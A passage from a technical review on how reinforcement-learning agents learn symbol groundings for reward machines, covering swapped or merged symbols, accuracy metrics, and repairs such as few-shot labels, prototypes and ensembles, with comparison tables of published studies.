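| 2 | the lava | walks into the lava |

The danger is greatest when the agent has to follow an instruction without feedback. If the new task came with rewards, the grounder could learn from them, as it does in multi-task training.

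An explanation that uses the learned symbols can give the wrong reason for a correct action. When the driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights stops for a pedestrian, it may report that it stopped for a red light. An engineer reading the grid-world agent's log would find "door" at the step where the agent reached the pickaxe.

Formal verification can miss a wrongly learned symbol. Suppose a verification program proves that a controller never makes "lava" true. The proof is about the grounder's output, so if the grounder labels the pickaxe "lava", the proof guarantees only that the agent never visits the pickaxe. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the mistake, because its logic is sound.

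### Scoring the grounder on labelled images

The most direct test is to compare the grounder's outputs with the true symbols on a small set of labeled observations. In a simulator, these labels take no extra work to collect, because the program that computes the rewards already uses them. A confusion matrix shows the results, with a row for each true symbol and a column for each symbol the grounder can output. The entry in row "door" and column "gem" is the share of door images that the grounder labels "gem". The diagonal gives the accuracy for each symbol.

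Two scores summarise the matrix. *Plain accuracy* is another name for grounder accuracy, the share of images that receive the intended symbol. *Rematched accuracy* is the highest accuracy that any one-to-one renaming of the grounder's outputs can reach. With five symbols, a program can simply try all 120 renamings. The table shows both scores for a test set with equal numbers of all five symbols, along with a collapse score explained below:

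| What the grounder does | Plain accuracy | Rematched accuracy | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps pickaxe and door | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| Rotates the names of pickaxe, lava and door | 40% | 100% | 0 |
| Labels the gem "empty" | 80% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Swaps pickaxe and door, and labels the gem "empty" | 40% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Labels everything "empty" | 20% | 20% | 0.8 |

Plain accuracy ranks the merged gem above the swap, although the swap is much easier to fix. A grounder with 100% rematched accuracy has separated all the symbols and only has the wrong names for some of them. A merge loses information that renaming can't restore.

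Marconato and colleagues recommend the collapse score as a further check. It is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of symbols and p is the number of columns with at least one nonzero entry. The score cannot detect a swap, and a single stray image labelled "gem" is enough to make the "gem" column nonzero and bring the score back to 0. It is therefore best read alongside the matrix.

If training picked one of the any-order task's 24 mappings at random, the average plain accuracy would be 40% and the average rematched accuracy 90%. The plain accuracy would look like a failure of perception, even though the grounder had learned nearly everything it could from the rewards.

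Plain accuracy is the right score when the agent was given the author's formula, because the author expects the names in it to keep their meaning. When the agent also learned the automaton, its symbols have only numbers, not names, so rematched accuracy is the only meaningful score. Reporting both takes no extra work and separates naming errors from perception errors.

If the rematched accuracy is high, the best renaming also repairs the symbols. The existing policy has learned what each entry of the belief means under the old names, so the simplest approach is to leave that policy and its grounder unchanged and use the renamed outputs for everything new. Renaming requires a model that separates the true symbols, and Marconato and colleagues warn that a model trained without labels is unlikely to do this by chance. Renaming is more likely to work for the grid-world tasks, because every mapping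 that fits the any-order task keeps the three targets apart.

### How the choice of images changes the score

An agent in a grid world mostly sees empty cells. If 95% of the test frames show an empty cell, a grounder that always outputs "empty" has a plain accuracy of 95%, but the average of its five per-symbol accuracies is only 20%.

The effect is large for better grounders too. In the grid world of Pannacci and colleagues, 10 of the 49 cells hold one of five items and the other 39 are empty. Consider a grounder that recognises every empty cell but only half of the images of each item:

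| Test images | Share that are empty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of the five items and of empty cells | 17% | 58% |
| A 12-step route that visits three items | 75% | 88% |
| Cells drawn evenly from the whole grid | 80% | 90% |
| Frames that are 95% empty | 95% | 98% |

A published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they chose the images. In the image-sequence experiments of Andreoni and colleagues, every symbol was equally likely at every step, so they measured accuracy on a balanced sample. Their 89% accuracy with eight symbols means that the grounder recognised most images of most symbols.

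Pannacci and colleagues do not say which observations they used to measure the grounder's 95% accuracy in FlatWorld, the plane with coloured zones. Their training setup includes a validation buffer, so the images may come from the agent's own episodes. In the grid world, each item fills 4.1% of the cells, so a grounder that never recognised one of the five items could still score 95.9% on evenly sampled cells. In FlatWorld, the score of a grounder that missed one colour entirely would depend on the size of the zones. As noted earlier, the agent's success on the partially ordered tasks makes such an error unlikely there, but the agent failed on the avoidance tasks, so its performance gives no similar evidence for them.

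A test set can be small if it contains enough images of each symbol. If the grounder gets 20% of gem images wrong, it will still label ten random gem images all correctly about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. Sampling frames at random is an inefficient way to collect these images. If 95% of frames are empty and the rest are split equally among the other four symbols, a person would have to look through about 800 frames to find ten gems.

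Analyzing the specification shows which images to label first because it identifies where systematic errors can occur. Testing is still needed to find out whether they do. When Xu repeated the digit experiments with a separate network for each digit, the networks made 101 systematic mistakes on products, again all where the product was 0. Systematic errors were also possible for twelve other results, but the networks made none there. In a temporal task, the things to check are symbols that play the same role and observations made after the automaton reaches an absorbing state.

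### Tests without labelled images

A new formula can reveal a swap if it treats the swapped symbols differently. After training on the any-order task, "pickaxe, then lava, then door" works under only one of the six namings of the targets. The earlier pair of formulas, "pickaxe, then lava" and "door, then gem", tests all five symbols. "Eventually door" is a poor test because an agent looking in the wrong place may still reach the door by chance.

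An agent can also fail a new formula because it acts badly, as even the agent with true labels did on the FlatWorld avoidance tasks. Testing the grounder on recorded episodes avoids this problem. A person judges whether each episode satisfies the new formula, and a program checks the same episodes using the grounder and the formula's automaton. If a recording shows the agent visiting the pickaxe and then the door, but the grounder has those names swapped, the program will wrongly mark "pickaxe, then door" as failed. The person makes one judgement per episode and doesn't have to label individual frames.

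Comparing several training runs requires no human judgement. Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models to high accuracy and checking whether they assign the same symbols to the same inputs. If the specification has many shortcuts, the models will probably learn different ones, but if it has none, all models that fit the data perfectly must agree.

For the any-order task, five runs that picked their namings at random would all agree on the targets once in 6⁴ = 1,296 cases. For a task that allows only one swap, such as F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c, five runs would agree once in 16 cases and ten runs once in 512. Agreement does not prove that the symbols are right, though, because runs that share an architecture and images may all lean towards the same wrong naming.

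Reinforcement learning studies already repeat each experiment with several random seeds, so this comparison would add almost no work. Umili and colleagues trained five agents per task, and running the five grounders on the same 25 cells would have shown how often they disagreed.

### What the studies measured

The table shows which of these measures the main studies reported. *Return* is the policy's total reward, and *sequence accuracy* includes tests of how well a model predicts rewards on recorded episodes.

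| Study | Return | Sequence accuracy | Symbol accuracy | New formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Reward Machines* | yes | yes | noted that pickaxe and gem were confused | no |
| Umili and colleagues, 2024 | yes | no | no | no |
| *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* | yes | no | no | no |
| *DeepDFA*, 2026 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Andreoni and colleagues, 2026 | no policy | yes | yes, balanced sample | no |
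| Kuo and colleagues | yes, as success rate | no | no explicit symbols | yes |
| Pannacci and colleagues | yes | no | yes, sample not stated | yes |
| Shehab and colleagues | no | no | exact match up to renaming on the patrol task | no |
| *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* | yes | agent's own rewards against true ones | no | yes |

High return is evidence that the policy had the information it needed, but not that the learned symbols are named correctly, because a policy can earn full reward with wrong names.

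High sequence accuracy is evidence that the grounder and the automaton together predict outcomes. On its own, it is weak evidence that individual symbols are correct. In the Gödel results, 86% of sequences were classified correctly, but only a fifth of the images were.

A theorem by Wang and colleagues (2023), which Marconato and colleagues reproduce, shows how weak the link between output accuracy and symbol accuracy can be, even under good conditions. It covers classifiers that read k images separately and then apply a known rule, where the rule gives a different output for k copies of one symbol than for k copies of any other. The error rate on single symbols is then at most a constant times the k-th root of the error rate on outputs. If the constant is 1, an output error of 1% is compatible with a symbol error of up to 10% for two images and 63% for ten.

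The pickaxe-then-door task, with a reward only for completion, does not meet the condition, because an episode of ten pickaxes and an episode of ten doors both get no reward. By the theorem, every symbol can then be wrong while every output is right. This requires very uninformative data, such as the data an agent collects by standing still for whole episodes.

Symbol accuracy is direct evidence about meaning if the sample is balanced or the researchers report accuracy for each symbol. Plain accuracy is evidence that the names are right, but rematched accuracy is evidence only that the grounder groups observations correctly.

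**Success on new formulas** is evidence that every symbol with its own role in those formulas has the right name. It also tests what people usually want the symbols for. Among the methods that learn explicit symbols from rewards alone, only the one by Pannacci and colleagues is supported by both symbol accuracy and results on new formulas. Much of the other evidence concerns whether learned symbols are useful, and doesn't settle what they mean.

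### Repairing names with a few labels

The most reliable repair is to label a few observations and add a second term to the training loss, which penalises the grounder when it misclassifies them. Each label removes the mappings that contradict it. For the any-order task, assuming the grounder treats all images of one symbol alike, the count falls as follows:

| Labelled so far | Mappings left |
|---|---|
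| nothing | 24 |
| pickaxe | 8 |
| pickaxe, lava | 4 |
| pickaxe, lava, gem | 2 |
| pickaxe, lava, gem, empty | 1 |

The door needs no label because it is the only target left. In general, a group of k interchangeable targets needs k − 1 labels, and each irrelevant symbol needs one of its own. If nobody will ever use the gem, two labels are enough.

These counts are minimums, because a real grounder may memorize the one labelled picture of a pickaxe and keep its old name for other pickaxe pictures, especially when they look different. The labels are probably best supplied at the start of training, since an established naming is hard to change by gradient descent.

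When several symbols can be true at once, Marconato and colleagues point out that ruling out every shortcut requires, in the worst case, a label for each combination, which means 32 labels for five independent symbols. With fewer, a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. According to their overview, labels removed all shortcuts on benchmarks of digit arithmetic and visual logic but not on a driving benchmark with real dashcam images.

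A pretrained vision-language model could supply the labels with less effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can misidentify even basic concepts. This matters less if the grounder has already learned from rewards to separate the symbols, because the model then only has to name each group. Suppose it names each image correctly with probability 0.6 and otherwise always gives the same wrong name. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 images of a group gives the right name about 98% of the time. The vote would fail if the model misidentified every picture of the pickaxe in the same way. None of the studies above has tried using rewards to separate the symbols and a pretrained model to name them.

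### Facts about the environment

Adding a constraint to the specification can also remove ambiguity. In the driving example, Marconato and colleagues add the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. A grounder that labels pedestrians "red light" then breaks the rule whenever a pedestrian and a green light appear together. The repair works only if the training data contain such scenes.

In reinforcement learning, a constraint that rules out wrong mappings can also change the task. Forbidding the gem in the any-order task reduces the 24 mappings to 6, but the agent may then no longer touch the gem. Using a fact about the environment avoids this problem. In the grid world of Pannacci and colleagues, for example, every episode starts on an empty cell. If the same were true in the any-order task, an extra loss term could require the grounder to label the first image of every episode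 "empty". This would provide a label without manual annotation and leave 12 of the 24 mappings.

This repair takes expertise, because someone has to find a fact that is true, relevant and visible in the data. In some tasks that is impossible. The rules of addition, for instance, are fixed, so nobody can edit them to help a digit classifier. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for this repair.

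### Losses that discourage merging

Several repairs add a loss term that needs no labels. These terms mainly prevent merges and can miss swaps, because a grounder with two names swapped satisfies them as well as the correct one does.

**Diversity.** The simplest method averages the grounder's output probabilities over a batch of images and rewards high entropy, which measures how evenly the average is spread over the symbols. A grounder that labels everything "empty" has an entropy of 0, while an even spread over five symbols gives the maximum, ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

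This suits data sets where the symbols are about equally common, but in an agent's experience they are not. If 95% of frames are empty and the other four symbols share the rest, the entropy of even a perfect grounder's average prediction is only 0.27. Pushing it towards the maximum of 1.61 would teach the grounder to find doors and gems in empty cells. A sensible adaptation would be to aim for each symbol's expected frequency instead of equal frequencies. Marconato and colleagues report no proof that diversity losses reduce shortcuts, and on the driving benchmark the method did not remove them.

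**Reconstruction.** A second network, the decoder, is trained to redraw the input from the predicted symbol. If the grounder gives the gem and the empty cell the same symbol, the decoder cannot reliably draw the right one, and the loss stays high. For the any-order task, this would remove the 12 mappings that merge the two and leave the 12 that are one-to-one, so three labels would be enough instead of four.

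Reconstruction worked on digit arithmetic, where the symbol determines most of the picture. In a grid world, the image shows the whole map but the symbol describes only the agent's cell, so it determines very little of the image. In Pannacci and colleagues' images that cell is always in the middle, so the decoder could redraw just that patch. With coordinates as input, reconstruction would probably do harm, because the best way to recover a position from one of five symbols is to divide the map into five regions, regardless of where the items are. For street scenes, Marconato and colleagues note that the decoder would need extra information such as object outlines.

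**Contrastive learning** trains the grounder to give the same symbol to two altered versions of one image, such as shifted copies, and different symbols to different images. This is easier than training a decoder. But when 95% of frames are empty, two random frames show the same symbol about 90% of the time, so the loss would mostly push apart images that should get the same symbol. The alterations also must not change the symbol an image shows, and rotating a handwritten digit may do so. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results or guarantees for contrastive learning as a repair for shortcuts.

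**Smoothing** keeps the grounder from becoming very confident, which rules out shortcuts that commit to one wrong symbol. It works poorly for long episodes because the matrix layer multiplies probabilities over time. Suppose the grounder can give its most likely symbol a probability of at most 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other four. After 30 steps on empty cells, the layer would compute a probability of 0.975³⁰ ≈ 0.47 that the agent never touched lava. Smoothing also works against labels and reconstruction, which both push the grounder towards definite answers.

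### Prototypes

Another way to use a few labelled examples is to build a prototype for each symbol. A network turns each image into a vector, and a symbol's prototype is the average vector of its labelled examples. The closer a new image's vector is to a symbol's prototype, the higher the probability the grounder gives that symbol.

Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the pickaxe prototype, 2 from the door and 3 from each of the other three. A softmax over the negative distances gives 0.56 for "pickaxe", 0.21 for "door" and 0.08 for each of the others. An extra loss term trains the network to classify the labelled examples correctly.

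The advantage over ordinary labels is that all images of pickaxes tend to move together. If the network places them near one another, a single labelled example is enough to label the whole group. According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proved that when the symbols form separate clusters, one labelled example per symbol reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every example. On benchmarks, the method succeeds on arithmetic and visual logic and fails on driving scenes, as ordinary labels do.

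The method depends on the observations forming clusters. Icons in a grid world do so easily, as would similar-looking doors. Coordinates do not, because the empty cells are scattered across the map and their average position could be next to the door.

### Ensembles that expose the ambiguity

When no repair is practical, it still helps to know which symbols are unreliable. A single trained model's confidence is a poor guide, because it is usually just as high for shortcut symbols as for correct ones. The method *bears* (Marconato and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of classifiers with an added loss term that pushes them towards different solutions. The classifiers have to agree on any symbol the specification fixes but can disagree on the rest, which makes their averaged prediction uncertain there. Five to ten classifiers were enough in practice. A newer alternative, NeSyDM, obtains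 similar uncertainty from a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols step by step and so can represent dependencies between them.

These methods were built for static inputs. In a temporal task, each member would need its own copy of the automaton. Suppose two grounders assign "pickaxe" and "door" in opposite ways. Averaging their symbols and then running one automaton would make the belief go wrong in the same way as with a single undecided grounder. With separate automata, both members correctly reach certainty, and they differ only in their symbols.

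An ensemble also shows what to label next. If its members covered all 24 mappings of the any-order task evenly, the pickaxe would have three equally likely names and the gem two, so it would be better to label a target such as the pickaxe first. The lava and the door would then each have two possible names left. Marconato and colleagues report needing fewer labels when they chose them by an ensemble's uncertainty than by a single model's.

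The table compares the repairs. The counts for reconstruction and diversity are for the best case, and the last column covers the studies described here.

| Repair | Mappings left of 24 | Evidence on static tasks | Tried on temporal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labels | 1 | worked on arithmetic and visual logic, not on driving | only with large labelled sets |
| Prototypes | 1 | same as labels | no |
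| Adding the fixed-order and never-the-gem tasks | 1 | multi-task training worked on arithmetic | yes, with 10,000 formulas |
| Known empty starting cell | 12 | none | no |
| Reconstruction | 12 | worked on arithmetic | no |
| Diversity | 12 | did not work on driving, otherwise untested | no |
| Ensemble | 24, but visible | exposed ambiguity on several tasks | no |

### Learning the symbols from labelled data first

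In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the agent learns its symbols before its policy, through supervised training on a fixed set of labelled episodes. It then receives a reward machine for a new task, computes the symbols' values, the machine's state and the reward on its own, and trains its policy on those rewards.

The researchers tested this in two environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with six randomly placed objects. Its five symbols are three colours and two shapes, and two of them are true at once on any object. The training data were 5,000 episodes of 100 random steps. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Its 11 symbols describe which drawers are open, which boxes the robot has lifted and which box is in which drawer. The researchers steered the robot by hand for 350 episodes, never deliberately handling more than one box per episode.

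Random exploration almost never lifts a box, so the agent also needs guidance towards distant goals. From the same data, it learns one value function for each symbol and one for its negation. Each function estimates how quickly the agent could make its symbol true or, for a negation, false. For a condition with "and", the agent takes the minimum of the values, and for "or" the maximum, so ten learned functions cover every logical combination of GeoGrid's five symbols. To value a transition of the reward machine, the agent multiplies the value of the transition's condition by the reward expected afterwards.

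Taking the minimum of the symbols' values can overestimate the value of satisfying them together. Suppose the agent stands next to a red circle and a green triangle, while the only red triangle is eight steps away. "Red" and "triangle" each have a value of 1, so the estimate for "red and triangle" is also 1, although the true value is about 0.81 with the discount used in GeoGrid. The estimates only provide a bonus for progress, so such errors should mostly affect the speed of learning. However, the researchers used a variant of the bonus that lacks the usual guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged, because it worked much better.

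The table shows average total rewards under the true labels, over five training runs. The "single reward network" predicted each task's rewards from the same labelled episodes, without using the reward machine.

| Task | Full method | Without the bonus | Single reward network | Best episode in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three triangles in a set order | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, repeated as often as possible | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 | 3 |
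| All six objects, in order of colour | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| One object of each colour, never a triangle | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Robot: hold up the red box | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 736 |
| Robot: find and lift the green box | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In another task, the robot had to pick up all three boxes in order. No episode in the data succeeded, but the researchers report that the trained agent did better than the data here too. Because these results are on new tasks and scored with the true labels, they are strong evidence that the symbols mean what the specification's author intended.

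The drawback is the amount of labelled data. GeoGrid's 5,000 episodes contain half a million labelled frames, far more than the handful needed to settle the names in a symmetric task. A hand-written labelling function produced the labels, although the researchers say that people could provide them instead. In a simulator, this means writing the program that semi-supervised grounding was meant to avoid. A real robot would need the labelling function, or a person, only while collecting data.

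The other weakness is that nothing corrects the symbols afterwards. If the classifier mistakes some corner for an open drawer, the agent rewards itself for going there. For example, in DrawerWorld, the policy trained on the single reward network collected large rewards according to that network but almost none according to the true labels. The full method did not have this problem, and improving its own reward also improved the true one in every task. The researchers still warn that wrongly grounded symbols could lead to harmful behaviour, and that an attacker could craft inputs that make the agent wrongly detect that a step is complete.

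Correctly named symbols also make it easier to state tasks in plain language. The researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, to write reward machines from English descriptions of the four GeoGrid tasks, with five attempts each. The o3 model was always right. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but got one transition wrong in every attempt at the six-object task. If the grounder had swapped "red" and "blue", the agent would use the wrong objects even when following a correct machine.

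The two approaches could be combined by using a classifier trained on a small labelled set as the starting grounder in a neural reward machine. The labels would give the symbols their names, and training on any task that provides rewards would then correct the classifier's mistakes. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* lacks this correction step. None of the studies above has tested the combination.
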